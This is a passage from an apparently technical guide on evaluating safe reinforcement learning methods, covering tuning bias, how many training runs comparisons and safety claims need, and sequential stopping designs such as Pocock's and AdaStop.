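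### What tuning should aim at

Tuning on reward alone tends to select unsafe settings. PPO-Sauté shows the agent how much of its cost allowance remains. On all three sweep tasks, the same value of its budget discount gave the highest reward, but costs were between 84 and 102, against a limit of 25. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same trade-off for its method, IP3O. Reducing one parameter from 0.5 to 0.1 raised reward but led to frequent violations.

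A better rule is to choose the setting with the highest reward among those whose average cost is within the limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also recommends selecting on reward, cost and the limit together. Selecting on the share of safe runs would match some primary outcomes more closely, but with three runs per setting that share can take only four values, so many settings would tie.

A strict cut-off at the cost limit of 25 can be harsh when it rests on three runs. In the Point Push results, it would reject P3O at clip 0.1, which had a cost of 25.9. The best remaining P3O setting earned only 38.0, so P3O would drop from well above FOCOPS to below it. A cut-off can also let unsafe settings through. Suppose a setting's true mean cost is 26 and runs vary with a standard deviation of 5. The average of three runs will fall below 25 about 36 per cent of the time. Of 20 such settings, about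 seven will pass, and the one with the highest reward will probably exceed the limit on fresh seeds. Researchers can leave a margin by training with a target of, say, 23 while still judging the final policies against 25. They need to choose this margin before tuning and apply it to all the methods.

Some algorithms cannot directly target a given cost limit. PPOCost subtracts a weighted cost from the reward, so the weight determines how safe the result is. With a weight of 1, its final cost in CRAX ranged from 0.4 on one version of Humanoid Velocity to 418 on the hardest version of Point Push. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark with image observations, tested four weights and found PPOCost highly sensitive to them. Anyone who uses PPOCost to meet a limit has to search for a weight on each task, and those runs belong in its tuning budget.

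### Why tuning scores are too high

Suppose that a researcher tries 20 settings with three runs each, and that all 20 have the same true mean reward μ. If single runs vary with standard deviation σ, an average of three varies with standard deviation σ/√3. For normally distributed averages, the highest of 20 lies about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so

E[best average] ≈ μ + 1.87 × σ/√3 ≈ μ + 1.08σ

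With μ = 50 and σ = 10, the chosen setting will average about 61 in the tuning runs but about 50 on fresh seeds. Trying 100 settings instead of 20 raises the expected exaggeration to 1.45σ, while running each of the 20 settings ten times instead of three reduces it to 0.59σ. If the rival method has only one setting, also with three runs and the same true mean, the best of the 20 will score higher 20 times out of 21, because each of the 21 averages is equally likely to be the highest.

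Patterson and colleagues call this maximisation bias. It is usually smaller when a few settings are truly much better than the rest, because fewer settings then have a realistic chance of scoring highest.

Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, measured the problem on tasks without a cost limit. They tuned algorithms with automatic search tools, using 1, 3, 5 or 10 seeds to judge each setting, and then tested the chosen settings on new seeds. The table shows their results for PPO on Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum and lower scores are better. Random search picks settings at random, while DEHB trains briefly with many settings and continues only with the promising ones.

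| Tuning seeds | DEHB: tuning score | DEHB: new seeds | Random search: tuning score | Random search: new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.6 | 341.3 | 77.8 | 136.8 |
| 3 | 76.2 | 381.1 | 88.2 | 98.8 |
| 5 | 79.3 | 465.1 | 89.2 | 116.8 |
| 10 | 156.0 | 464.8 | 108.3 | 100.1 |

They also tested a third tool and a second task. In 22 of the 24 combinations of task, tool and number of tuning seeds, the score was worse on new seeds. Some of the gaps are very large, perhaps because a setting can succeed on the seeds used to choose it and fail on most others.

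Tuning on one seed is plainly risky, but the study doesn't establish how many to use instead. Eimer and colleagues conclude that using more than three generally made the results on new seeds worse. But random search with ten seeds gave nearly the best result on Acrobot and one of the best on the other task, and many scores varied widely between repetitions.

### Tune, freeze, then run fresh seeds

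The remedy is to choose settings on one group of seeds and measure performance on another. For a comparison of safe methods, the steps are:

1. For each algorithm, write down which hyperparameters to search, over what ranges, with which search tool and with how many runs of what length.
2. Choose the selection rule, including any safety margin and what to do if no setting meets the limit.
3. Run the search on the tuning seeds. If the best value lies at the edge of its range, widen the range and allow the other algorithms the same number of extra runs.
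4. Freeze the code and the chosen settings.
5. Train each method on seeds that played no part in tuning, and base the comparison only on these confirmatory runs.

The fourth step is also the natural time to register the plan for the confirmatory runs. If researchers adjust a setting after seeing the confirmatory results, the seeds used in those runs become tuning seeds, and the next comparison needs new ones. Running more evaluation episodes on a policy trained during tuning can't replace new seeds, because researchers chose the settings for their good results in the tuning runs.

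Tuning can take more computing than the comparison itself. Testing 20 settings for each of four algorithms, with three seeds per setting, takes 240 runs. A PPO run on Reacher Reach takes 13 minutes in CRAX, so 240 runs of that length would take 52 hours on one processor.

Patterson and colleagues consider the two-stage procedure a reasonable place to start, but note that it discards the tuning runs and does not account for the chance that the search picked the wrong setting. A hundred confirmatory runs give a precise estimate of performance at the chosen setting, but that setting may not be the algorithm's best. This weakens claims about the best the algorithm can do. Most comparisons need only a claim about the frozen method, which the problem does not affect.

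They also propose a way to estimate the best performance that needs less computation. For each setting, they resample its runs with replacement and compute the average, then take the highest average across settings. Repeating this many times shows how much the maximum varies, but as they describe it, the method still overestimates the best performance. The same inequality that makes the best of several averages too high applies again to the resampled averages, so the mean of the resampled maxima is at least as high as the original tuning score. Scoring the chosen setting only on the runs left out of each resample would avoid this.

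Patterson and colleagues insist that the seed is not a tunable hyperparameter. Unlike a good learning rate, which will usually help in further runs of the same task, a lucky seed only reproduces one good run. When they tried to reproduce published results for SAC, they came closest to the original figures by choosing the best 5 of 30 seeds, although this does not prove that the original researchers selected seeds this way.

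### Equal budgets and fully specified methods

At a minimum, Patterson and colleagues want the same number of hyperparameter settings tested for every algorithm. For example, if one algorithm has one hyperparameter and another has two, testing six values for the first algorithm matches testing all combinations of three values of one hyperparameter and two of the other for the second. CRAX did not do this. Its tables list 15 settings for P3O, five for PPO-Sauté and none for CRPO, which is also in the main comparison.

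Equal tuning budgets can favour algorithms with few hyperparameters. Six settings cover the range of one hyperparameter fairly well but cover combinations of two thinly, and a full grid of three values for each of seven hyperparameters has 2,187 combinations. Whether this is unfair depends on what the comparison is meant to show. Anyone who adopts an algorithm with many hyperparameters will face the same large search, so its poor result on a small budget is useful to them. That result is much weaker evidence of what the algorithm could achieve after a thorough search. Researchers who care about both questions can repeat the tuning with budgets of, say, 5, 20 and 80 settings and report results on fresh seeds for each.

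Random search reduces the disadvantage. Twenty random combinations include up to 20 different values of each hyperparameter, while a grid of that size may include only two or three. Eimer and colleagues found that one or two hyperparameters accounted for most of the variation in performance on each task, although these differed between tasks. Every algorithm also needs the same search tool. On three video games, DEHB with 64 runs achieved a better average rank than hand-tuned settings that had taken 810 runs.

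A different approach is to compare only fully specified methods, where the developers or a fixed rule have already set every hyperparameter. This requires no tuning, and the results are useful to someone who will run the software with its default settings. But the developers probably chose those defaults on particular tasks, and a method may do badly on others only because nobody adjusted it. The CRAX comparison largely takes this approach, so FOCOPS's win on Point Push is better evidence about the default configurations than about the algorithms.

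Researchers can also tune on a few tasks and keep those settings for the rest. The designers of a benchmark of 57 Atari games suggested tuning on five of them. In CRAX, tuning the clip on Point Goal alone would have been enough to find the improvement on Point Push, because a clip of 0.1 also gave PPO-Lagrangian its highest reward on Point Goal (37.2 at a cost of 24.9). But the gain on Point Goal was only about three points, so a search with three seeds could easily have missed it.

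## How many runs each method needs

After freezing the settings, researchers must decide how many confirmatory runs to give each method. The number depends mainly on how much a method's runs vary and on the smallest difference worth finding. Claims about average reward and claims about safety usually need different numbers of runs.

### Comparing two averages

A comparison can show a difference between two methods that are equally good (a false positive), or miss a difference that exists (a false negative). Researchers conventionally accept a false positive probability (α) of 5 per cent and aim for 80 per cent power. Power is the probability of detecting a true difference of a stated size, so 80 per cent power means a 20 per cent probability (β) of missing that difference.

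Suppose that each method has n runs, that the runs of both methods have standard deviation σ, and that the true means differ by δ. Each average has a variance of σ²/n. The variances of independent averages add up, so the gap between the two averages has a variance of 2σ²/n and a standard error of

SE = σ √(2/n)

If the true means are equal, the observed gap will exceed 1.96 standard errors, in one direction or the other, only 5 per cent of the time. This is the threshold for declaring a difference. If the true difference is δ, the observed gaps scatter around δ, and 80 per cent of them lie above δ − 0.84 SE. To reach 80 per cent power, that point has to sit on the threshold, so δ = (1.96 + 0.84) SE. Substituting the standard error and solving for n gives

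n = 2 (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² σ² / δ²

where z with subscript q is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q. With the usual choices this is about 15.7 σ²/δ². A difference of one standard deviation needs 16 runs per method, and a difference of half a standard deviation needs 63.

The formula treats σ as known, but a t-test estimates it from the same runs. Estimating σ adds about one run per method to the two results above and matters more in very small samples. For a difference of two standard deviations, the formula gives four runs per method, while a t-test needs about six.

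In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) used simulation to measure the power of six tests. For each sample size and difference, they drew 10,000 pairs of samples from normal distributions and counted how often each test found the difference. The table shows their results for Welch's t-test at the 5 per cent level. A dash marks a combination they did not simulate.

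| Runs per method | Difference of 0.5σ | Difference of 1σ | Difference of 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 12% | 37% |
| 5 | 9% | 27% | 77% |
| 10 | 19% | 55% | 99% |
| 20 | 34% | 86% | – |
| 50 | 69% | – | – |
| 100 | 94% | – | – |

With five runs per method, a researcher would miss a true difference of one standard deviation almost three times out of four. Colas and colleagues recommend about 100 runs to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, 20 for one standard deviation, and 5 to 10 for two. For half a standard deviation, the formula gives only 63 runs. Their figure is higher mainly because they didn't simulate any number of runs between 50 and 100.

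They also trained SAC and a similar algorithm, TD3, 192 times each on HalfCheetah, and SAC's mean reward was 0.93 standard deviations higher. They report that 10 to 15 runs of each would detect this difference with 80 per cent power. That seems optimistic, because the formula gives 19, and in their own simulation ten runs gave only 55 per cent power, even for a slightly larger difference. The real scores were not normally distributed, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

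A stricter α raises the number of runs needed. In the same simulations, Welch's test sometimes had a false positive rate of about 10 per cent when one method's scores were skewed, so Colas and colleagues suggest a threshold such as 0.01 in doubtful cases, which raises the number from 16 to 24. Comparing a new method with seven others requires 25 runs if α is 0.05 divided by seven, which keeps the family-wise error rate at 5 per cent.

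The difference δ should be the smallest one that would matter to someone choosing a method. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, gives the same advice. Using the gap seen in early runs instead tends to give a study too few runs. Researchers mostly continue with ideas that looked good early on, so those gaps tend to be larger than the true difference.

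### Estimating the spread from a pilot

The other unknown is σ, which researchers usually estimate from a small set of preliminary runs, called a pilot. For example, Colas and colleagues (2018) compared two versions of DDPG on HalfCheetah. Five pilot runs of each gave average rewards of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990, and the difference was not significant under Welch's test (p = 0.1). They calculated that if the true difference was as large as the observed one, a test with five runs of each version would miss it 51 per cent of the time, and a test with ten would miss it 19 per cent of the time. When they used ten runs of each, the difference was significant (p = 0.0037). Their calculation assumes a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in only one direction. The two-sided formula would give 12 runs.

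The standard deviations changed considerably between the two samples. With ten runs they were 1,086 and 1,454, so the version that had varied less in the pilot now varied more. Such changes are normal in small samples. The table below assumes normally distributed scores and gives 95 per cent intervals for the true σ. The right-hand column shows how this uncertainty affects the calculation when the pilot's estimate gives 16 runs.

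| Pilot runs | True σ as a multiple of the estimate | Number of runs that may really be necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 5 to 620 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 6 to 130 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 8 to 53 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 10 to 34 |

Small pilots also underestimate σ on average, by about 6 per cent with five runs. In an example from Colas and colleagues, the correct σ leads to 17 runs per method for a difference of 0.9 standard deviations, but an estimate 40 per cent too low leads to only seven. Errors of that size are common with five pilot runs.

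Occasional failed runs make the problem worse. Suppose nine runs in ten score around 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and one in ten learns nothing and scores around 0. The standard deviation of all the runs is then about 16. A pilot of five runs has a 59 per cent chance of containing no failure, and its estimate of σ will then be about 5. Because the number of runs needed is proportional to σ², a study planned from that estimate will have about a tenth of the runs it needs.

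Colas and colleagues therefore recommend at least 20 pilot runs per method, and more confirmatory runs than the formula prescribes. A pilot of that size can take more computation than the study it is meant to plan. Using the tuning runs to estimate the variance takes less. If a researcher has tried 20 settings with three runs each, averaging the variance within each group of three over all 20 groups gives an estimate about as precise as one from 41 runs of a single setting. This works only if results vary by similar amounts under each setting, so it is safer to leave out settings under which the method barely learns.

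Researchers can sometimes reduce σ by pairing runs. If the same seed produces the same sequence of obstacle layouts for both methods, a difficult sequence lowers both scores, so its effect partly cancels out in their difference. With a correlation of ρ between paired scores, the number of runs needed is multiplied by 1 − ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 would reduce 16 runs to about 8. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) describes this effect in a multi-agent economic simulation. In deep reinforcement learning, the correlation may be close to zero because the two methods use the same random sequence differently, so it is unwise to plan a smaller study around an unmeasured correlation.

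### How many runs a safety claim needs

None of this shows how many runs it takes to support a claim that a method rarely produces an unsafe policy. Suppose that a proportion p of a method's runs end above the cost limit. The probability that n independent runs are all safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. If all n runs turn out to be safe, the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

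p_upper = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all safe | Upper bound on the unsafe share |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

In the earlier invented example, all ten of method B's runs were safe and two of method A's ten were unsafe. B's true share of unsafe runs could still be as high as 26 per cent, which is more than the 20 per cent observed for A.

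Some recent papers report such bounds. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language-model training, gives an upper limit of 37 per cent for the probability of an outcome that occurred in none of eight runs. The one-sided formula gives 31 per cent. The paper's limit is higher because it uses a two-sided interval with 2.5 per cent in each tail. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) used 50 seeds per method, and its two-sided interval for an event that never occurs is 0 to 7.1 per cent.

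As with averages, extra evaluation episodes cannot replace training runs. If one policy has no collision in 128 episodes, the formula puts its collision probability per episode below 2.3 per cent, but this bound applies only to that policy. *Probe with Participation Trophies* likewise does not count its 200 test questions as independent training seeds.

The figure of 59 is also a minimum, because it is enough only if every run is safe. If a method's true unsafe share is 1 per cent, all 59 runs will be safe only 55 per cent of the time. A plan that allows one unsafe run needs 93 runs to keep the bound below 5 per cent, and would succeed 76 per cent of the time with the same true share. A plan that allows two needs 124 runs and would succeed 87 per cent of the time. Researchers have to choose a plan beforehand. Adding runs after a failure until the bound looks acceptable gives a misleading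 result, unless the plan included a rule for adding runs in stages, which a later section explains.

Comparing two methods' safe-run shares can take even more runs. For true shares p₁ and p₂, the formula for averages becomes approximately

n = (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a difference between 80 and 95 per cent takes about 73 runs per method, and detecting one between 80 and 90 per cent takes about 197. With ten runs each, even a large difference may be due to chance. If A and B were equally safe and two of their 20 runs failed, both failures would be A's 24 per cent of the time. If one method had no failures in its ten runs, the other would need at least five for an exact two-sided test to find a significant difference at the 5 per cent level.

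About 60 runs per method would therefore be enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation in reward and, if every run is safe, to put an upper bound of 5 per cent on the share of unsafe runs. On CRAX's Reacher Reach, 60 PPO runs take 13 hours.

### What CRAX found with 20 runs

Tomilin and colleagues measured the effect of adding runs. They trained all eight of their methods, including unconstrained PPO, 20 times on each of the eight Level 1 tasks, for a total of 1,280 runs. They calculated the 95 per cent confidence interval of the final score for different numbers of runs and expressed half its width as a percentage of the mean. Averaged over tasks, methods, reward and cost, this half-width was about 90 per cent with two runs, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. They conclude that further runs bring little improvement on most tasks.

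With ten runs, the half-width of the interval was still around 30 per cent on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway, compared with about 5 per cent on Point Goal and Point Circle. Doubling the number of runs to 20 helped little on the hardest tasks, where Tomilin and colleagues again report about 30 per cent. A larger sample is more likely to include one of the occasional runs that never learn a useful policy, which widens the interval.

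On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20, because the first three happened to agree. For a single method with normally distributed scores, this would happen only about 3 or 4 per cent of the time. Each interval width reported here is an average over eight methods, so luck is even less likely to explain the result on both tasks. A more plausible cause is that most runs score similarly and a few fail. A researcher who stopped after three runs could not have told from the interval that more runs would widen it.

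Part of the steep early improvement comes from the interval formula. The usual t interval multiplies the sample's standard deviation by a factor that allows for the error in estimating σ. Including the division by √n, this factor is 9.0 for two runs, 2.5 for three, 1.24 for five, 0.72 for ten and 0.47 for twenty. If Tomilin and colleagues used this interval, its width was almost certain to fall sharply between two and five runs on any task. The factor still falls by about 60 per cent between five and twenty runs, which is worthwhile when two methods are close.

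### Why Jordan and colleagues ask for hundreds

Jordan and colleagues concluded that many more runs are needed. They tested eight algorithms on 14 small environments, such as balancing a pole and crossing a grid. They ran each combination of algorithm and environment about 334,000 times, enough to treat the results as the true distribution of scores. They then simulated 1,000 studies at each of several sample sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs per combination, by sampling from these runs. For each study, they calculated 95 per cent bootstrap intervals for each algorithm's overall score across the environments, and they counted how often the intervals missed the true scores.

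The intervals missed the true value too often in small samples. Jordan and colleagues advise against relying on them with fewer than 100 runs per combination, but their text and figure caption differ slightly. According to the text, intervals for an overall score with equal weights become reliable only above 100 runs. The caption gives 50 runs for equal weights and 100 when the environments' weights come from solving a mathematical game, so that no algorithm can come first merely because of the weighting. According to the caption, 10 runs were enough when the game also determined which algorithms were used to put scores on a common scale, but those intervals were often too wide to separate the algorithms.

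A reliable interval can still be too wide to rank algorithms. With 100 runs, the average interval was 0.15 wide for equal weights and 0.18 for the game-based weights, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1. Identifying the best algorithm could therefore take hundreds or thousands of runs, depending on how close the others were. Three well-separated algorithms were much easier to rank than three similar ones.

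The threshold of 100 applies to the bootstrap, which performs badly in small samples because a few scores represent the whole distribution poorly. With five runs, a bootstrap interval for a mean is typically only about two-thirds as wide as a t interval. Colas and colleagues also found that the bootstrap gave too many false positives and advise against it below 50 runs, while Welch's test performed better. Switching to t intervals would not have made the ranking reliable, though, because the intervals were considerably wider when Jordan and colleagues repeated their simulations that way. A later section explains how to calculate t intervals.

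The two studies therefore address different questions. Tomilin and colleagues examined how quickly the interval around one method's score on one task narrows with more runs, and the early runs always narrow it most. Jordan and colleagues examined whether the intervals for all the algorithms are correct at the same time and narrow enough to identify the best one. The narrowing can slow down long before an interval is narrow enough to separate two methods.

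Based on the CRAX figures, some comparisons need hundreds of runs. A half-width of 30 per cent with ten runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about 42 per cent of the mean. Detecting a 10 per cent difference in the mean would then take 15.7 × (42/10)², or about 280 runs per method. On Point Goal and Point Circle, where the half-width was 5 per cent, the standard deviation is about 7 per cent of the mean and eight runs would be enough. These numbers are rough because the published half-widths combine different methods and combine reward with cost. Jordan and colleagues studied small tasks without a cost limit, so their exact thresholds may not apply to safe reinforcement learning.

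### When only five runs are affordable

With five runs per method, Welch's test still detects a very large difference, of two standard deviations, about three times out of four. All five runs of one method beating all five of the other is also fairly strong evidence, because this would happen only 2 times in 252 if the methods were equally good. With three runs each, a complete separation like this would happen 2 times in 20, so a test based only on ranks can never reach the 5 per cent level.

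A significant result from only a few runs can exaggerate the difference between methods. With five runs per method, the observed gap usually has to exceed about 1.5 standard deviations to be significant. If the true difference is half a standard deviation, most significant results will exaggerate it about threefold or more. A non-significant result doesn't show that two methods are equally good. A paper with five runs should report the difference with its interval and show each run's result separately, so that readers can see any failed run. Colas and colleagues recommend plotting every learning curve when there are fewer than about ten.

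If all five runs of a method meet the safety limit, a paper can report that, along with the upper bound of 45 per cent on the share of runs that are unsafe. This is not enough evidence to call the method reliably safe.

Researchers can also run each method more times in the same computing time by comparing fewer methods. Testing eight methods on eight tasks with five runs each takes 320 runs, as does testing two methods on the same tasks with 20 runs each. In the simulations by Jordan and colleagues, including more environments reduced the uncertainty about overall performance, while comparing fewer algorithms usually made the best one easier to identify. This suggests dropping weak competing methods before dropping tasks. Comparing a new method with only one other can't show that it is the best available, but the extra runs give much stronger evidence about how the two compare.

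Jordan and colleagues go further and argue that benchmark rankings should not be the only evidence for an algorithmic idea. Even a reliable ranking shows only which algorithm did better, not why. They want more "scientific testing", meaning experiments that test a hypothesis about how an algorithm works. Patterson and colleagues similarly distinguish scientific studies from demonstrations of what a system can do, and argue that the aim should be to understand an algorithm's properties rather than to show that it is good.

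Jordan and colleagues studied two ways of encouraging exploration in a simple world of four rooms. One gives the agent extra reward for unfamiliar actions, and the other starts episodes in places the agent has rarely visited. They measured how close the learned policy came to the best possible future reward from every position in the rooms. Starting in rarely visited places improved behaviour over a larger part of the world than the extra reward did, and worked about as well as starting at random. This suggests that the choice of starting position is what matters, which a final score from the usual start would not have shown.

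Some of these experiments need only a single training run. Jordan and colleagues suggest saving an algorithm's state partway through training, changing one component, training briefly, measuring the effect and then returning to the saved state. With PPO-Lagrangian, for example, a researcher could train from the same saved state once with the penalty λ fixed and once with λ free to change, then compare the resulting costs. Repeating this at several points in training would show what the changing penalty does in that run, although other runs might respond differently.

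This approach still requires repeated runs. Jordan and colleagues used 100 runs per condition in their exploration experiments, and they acknowledge that scientific tests are not always easier to analyse. Someone choosing a method for a robot also needs to know which one performs better. Jordan and colleagues would keep benchmarks to check that an idea works outside a small, controlled experiment, and would have researchers present results from a few runs as examples of what can happen rather than as a ranking.

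## Adding runs in stages without raising the error rate

Adding runs only when the first test is not significant raises the false positive rate. Suppose a researcher trains two methods five times each, as planned, and the difference in reward has a p-value of 0.08, so they train each method five more times and test again. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* notes that researchers often see this as a legitimate way to increase power, and the extra runs do make the averages more precise. But the researcher would have stopped and published if the first p-value had been 0.04, so the second test can add false positives but never remove one from the first.

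Freuli, Noventa and Lombardi (2026), in *New frontiers in the p-hacking practices*, call this data peeking and show how the errors add up. If two methods are equally good, the first test at the 5 per cent level gives a false positive in 5 per cent of studies. The other 95 per cent go on to a second test, which combines old and new runs and gives a false positive in roughly another 3 per cent of all studies, for a total of about 8 per cent. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives totals of 14 per cent for five tests, 19 per cent for ten and 37 per cent for a hundred. A script that tests again after every new training run can easily reach a hundred tests. A researcher who keeps adding runs and testing this way will eventually find a "significant" difference between any two methods, even if they are equally good.

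### Planned interim analyses in clinical trials

Cancer researchers also analysed results while their trials were still running. Pocock reports a survey of 40 trials in which 33 investigators had done this. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

His remedy is the group sequential design. Researchers decide in advance how many times they will look at the data, and use a stricter threshold at every look to keep the total false positive rate at 5 per cent. The table applies his results to a true difference of one standard deviation and 90 per cent power, with runs in place of patients.

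| Looks | False positives if every look uses 0.05 | Threshold that keeps the total at 5% | Maximum runs per method | Average runs per method if the difference is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 21 | 21 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.0294 | 23 | 16 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.0158 | 25 | 14 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.0106 | 27 | 14 |

Taking five looks at the data reduces the average study size by about a third when the difference is real. When there is no difference, the study usually runs to its maximum size, which is 20 per cent larger than a study with a single look. Pocock saw little advantage in more than five looks.

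Pocock illustrates the design with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. With five planned looks at the data, a difference needed a p-value below 0.0158 at one of them to count as significant. At the last look, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other, giving a p-value of about 0.039. This would be significant in an ordinary test but was not under the group sequential design, and he described the result as interesting but inconclusive.

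A year later, O'Brien and Fleming published a design with very strict early thresholds and a final threshold of about 0.041 for five looks. The lymphoma result would just have passed under this design. Researchers therefore have to choose the boundary before they see the data, because otherwise they could pick whichever one gives the answer they want.

Both designs assume a fixed number of equally spaced looks. Error spending, which Lan and DeMets introduced in 1983, is more flexible. Researchers choose a function that sets how much of the 5 per cent error rate they may use by the time a given fraction of the data has arrived. A linear function, for example, allows 1 per cent after a fifth of the runs and 3 per cent after three fifths. If a computer failure delays a look, they calculate its threshold from the fraction of runs completed. The timing of the looks still must not depend on the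 results.

Pocock also worried that some investigators who see interim results lose interest, drop out or interfere with the randomisation. He suggested that a small committee, perhaps a statistician and a clinician from outside the trial, should watch the results and reveal them only when they justify stopping. Many trials now have an independent data monitoring committee, which can recommend stopping for benefit, harm or futility. Futility means that the trial has little chance of showing a benefit even if it continues. Stopping for futility cannot create a false claim of benefit, but it can miss a real benefit.

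A benchmark study can use a script instead of a committee to run the planned test. The script can print only "continue" or "stop", so that nobody is tempted to adjust a method halfway through.

### A permutation test by hand

Pocock's thresholds rely on averages behaving roughly like normal variables, which is doubtful for five training runs whose scores form clusters. A permutation test avoids this assumption. Suppose method A's five runs score 30, 31, 36, 39 and 45, and method B's score 20, 22, 25, 28 and 34. The averages are 36.2 and 25.8, a gap of 10.4. If the methods produce the same distribution of scores, the labels A and B are arbitrary, and any five of the ten scores were equally likely to be A's. There are 252 ways to choose five scores from ten. Only four of them put A ahead by at least 10.4:

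| Scores labelled A | Gap between the averages |
|---|---|
| 31, 34, 36, 39, 45 | 12.0 |
| 30, 34, 36, 39, 45 | 11.6 |
| 28, 34, 36, 39, 45 | 10.8 |
| 30, 31, 36, 39, 45 (the actual result) | 10.4 |

Swapping the labels gives four more arrangements, with B ahead by the same amounts, so the two-sided p-value is 8/252, or 0.032. This is significant at the 5 per cent level in a single test. If the researcher had planned two looks at the data and allowed half of the 5 per cent for the first, the p-value at that look would have to be 0.025 or less. Only the three largest gaps would meet this threshold, the third with a p-value of 6/252, or 0.024. The actual gap is the fourth largest, so the study would continue.

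### How AdaStop works

AdaStop, the method that Mathieu and colleagues propose, combines permutation tests with a group sequential design and can compare several methods at once. The user chooses the number of runs per stage (N), the maximum number of stages (K), the permitted error α and the pairs of methods to compare. For each pair, the test statistic after k stages is

T = | Σ (A's scores in stage i − B's scores in stage i) |, summed over stages 1 to k

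which is the absolute difference between the two methods' total scores. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train each method N times and calculate T for every pair.
2. Shuffle the labels within each stage many times. After each shuffle, record the largest T among all the undecided pairs.
3. Set the boundary so that only a small share of the shuffles exceed it. The total error allowed by stage k is kα/K, a linear form of error spending. Shuffles that would already have ended the study at an earlier stage don't count towards the new boundary.
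4. If the largest actual T exceeds the boundary, declare that pair different and remove it. Recalculate the boundary for the remaining pairs and repeat until the largest remaining T falls short.
5. If any pairs are undecided, train the methods involved N more times and return to the shuffling, using all the scores so far. Stop after K stages.

Removing one pair at a time is called a step-down procedure, and it controls the family-wise error rate. Four methods form six pairs, and the largest of six chance differences will often look like a real one. AdaStop therefore compares the largest observed difference with the largest difference in each shuffle. After it removes a pair, the boundary for the other five stays the same or falls, which can make further differences easier to detect. A later section covers other corrections for multiple tests.

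With five runs per method in each stage, there are 126 ways to divide two methods' scores after the first stage and 31,752 after the second. When there are too many to check, the program uses a random sample, typically of 10,000 shuffles.

### What AdaStop found on MuJoCo

In one demonstration of AdaStop, Mathieu and colleagues compared SAC with PPO, DDPG and TRPO on two MuJoCo tasks, with a cap (B) of 30 runs per method. On HalfCheetah, AdaStop detected a difference between SAC and PPO after five runs of each. On Hopper, it detected differences between SAC and both DDPG and TRPO after ten runs, but had not detected one between SAC and PPO when both reached the cap.

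The HalfCheetah difference must have been very clear. If the cap was six stages of five runs, as in the larger AdaStop experiment, the error rate allowed at the first stage was at most 0.05/6, or 0.0083. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and 1/126 is 0.0079, so AdaStop could declare a difference at that stage only if every SAC run scored higher than every PPO run.

The Hopper result is less conclusive than the paper suggests, because the paper treats the non-significant difference between SAC and PPO as evidence that the two perform equally. Elsewhere, the paper says that SAC beat every other method on every task, which contradicts the Hopper result.

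Mathieu and colleagues also measured how many runs AdaStop saves, using Colas and colleagues' HalfCheetah scores for SAC and TD3. With up to five stages of four runs, AdaStop detected the difference 82 per cent of the time and used about 12 runs per method on average. Colas and colleagues needed 15 for 80 per cent power with an ordinary t-test. The saving is modest, and a researcher must still have enough computing time for 20 runs per method. Very small stages can make detection almost impossible. With two stages of two runs, AdaStop detected the difference only 0.5 per cent of the time, because there are too few ways to divide the scores between the two methods for any result to be extreme enough.

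Comparisons between similar methods need the most runs because they continue to the cap. An optional rule called early accept, similar to stopping for futility, drops a pair when the difference between the two methods is unusually small. On Walker2d, the comparison ended after ten runs per method with this rule, whereas DDPG and TRPO had needed 30 without it. The decisions were the same. Mathieu and colleagues have not yet proved guarantees for early accept.

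### Where the guarantee stops

For small samples, AdaStop is guaranteed to limit the probability of declaring two methods different when their scores have exactly the same distribution. Researchers usually want to know whether the averages differ, but two methods can have equal averages and very different distributions, and this guarantee does not cover that case.

Mathieu and colleagues tested AdaStop on simulated scores from two methods with the same average, using five stages of five runs and α at 5 per cent. When one method's scores formed two equal clusters and the other's formed one, AdaStop declared a difference up to 9.5 per cent of the time. This rose to 20 per cent when one method had a rare cluster of very high scores. A safe method whose cost is usually low but occasionally very high has this kind of distribution. In both tests the distributions did differ, so the declared differences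 were wrong only as claims about averages. The error rate for averages approaches 5 per cent as samples grow, and Mathieu and colleagues recommend setting the maximum number of runs to at least 30.

AdaStop also handles only one task and one score. If a researcher applies it separately to eight tasks, with α set at 5 per cent for each, the probability of at least one false positive could reach about 34 per cent.

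### Stopping on both reward and safety

A version for safe reinforcement learning would need rules for reward and safety together. The procedure below is inferred from the methods above and has not been tested.

A clear difference in reward shouldn't end the study on its own. Five runs per method were enough to separate SAC from PPO on HalfCheetah, but if all five runs of a method are safe, its true share of unsafe runs could still be as high as 45 per cent. The study should continue until both the reward and safety comparisons are settled or it reaches its cap on runs.

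For the safety test, AdaStop's small-sample guarantee would apply directly to the safe-run share, which is an advantage over mean cost. The guarantee would apply because each run is either safe or unsafe, so two methods with the same safe-run share have exactly the same distribution of this outcome. However, many runs have tied scores, which makes differences harder to detect.

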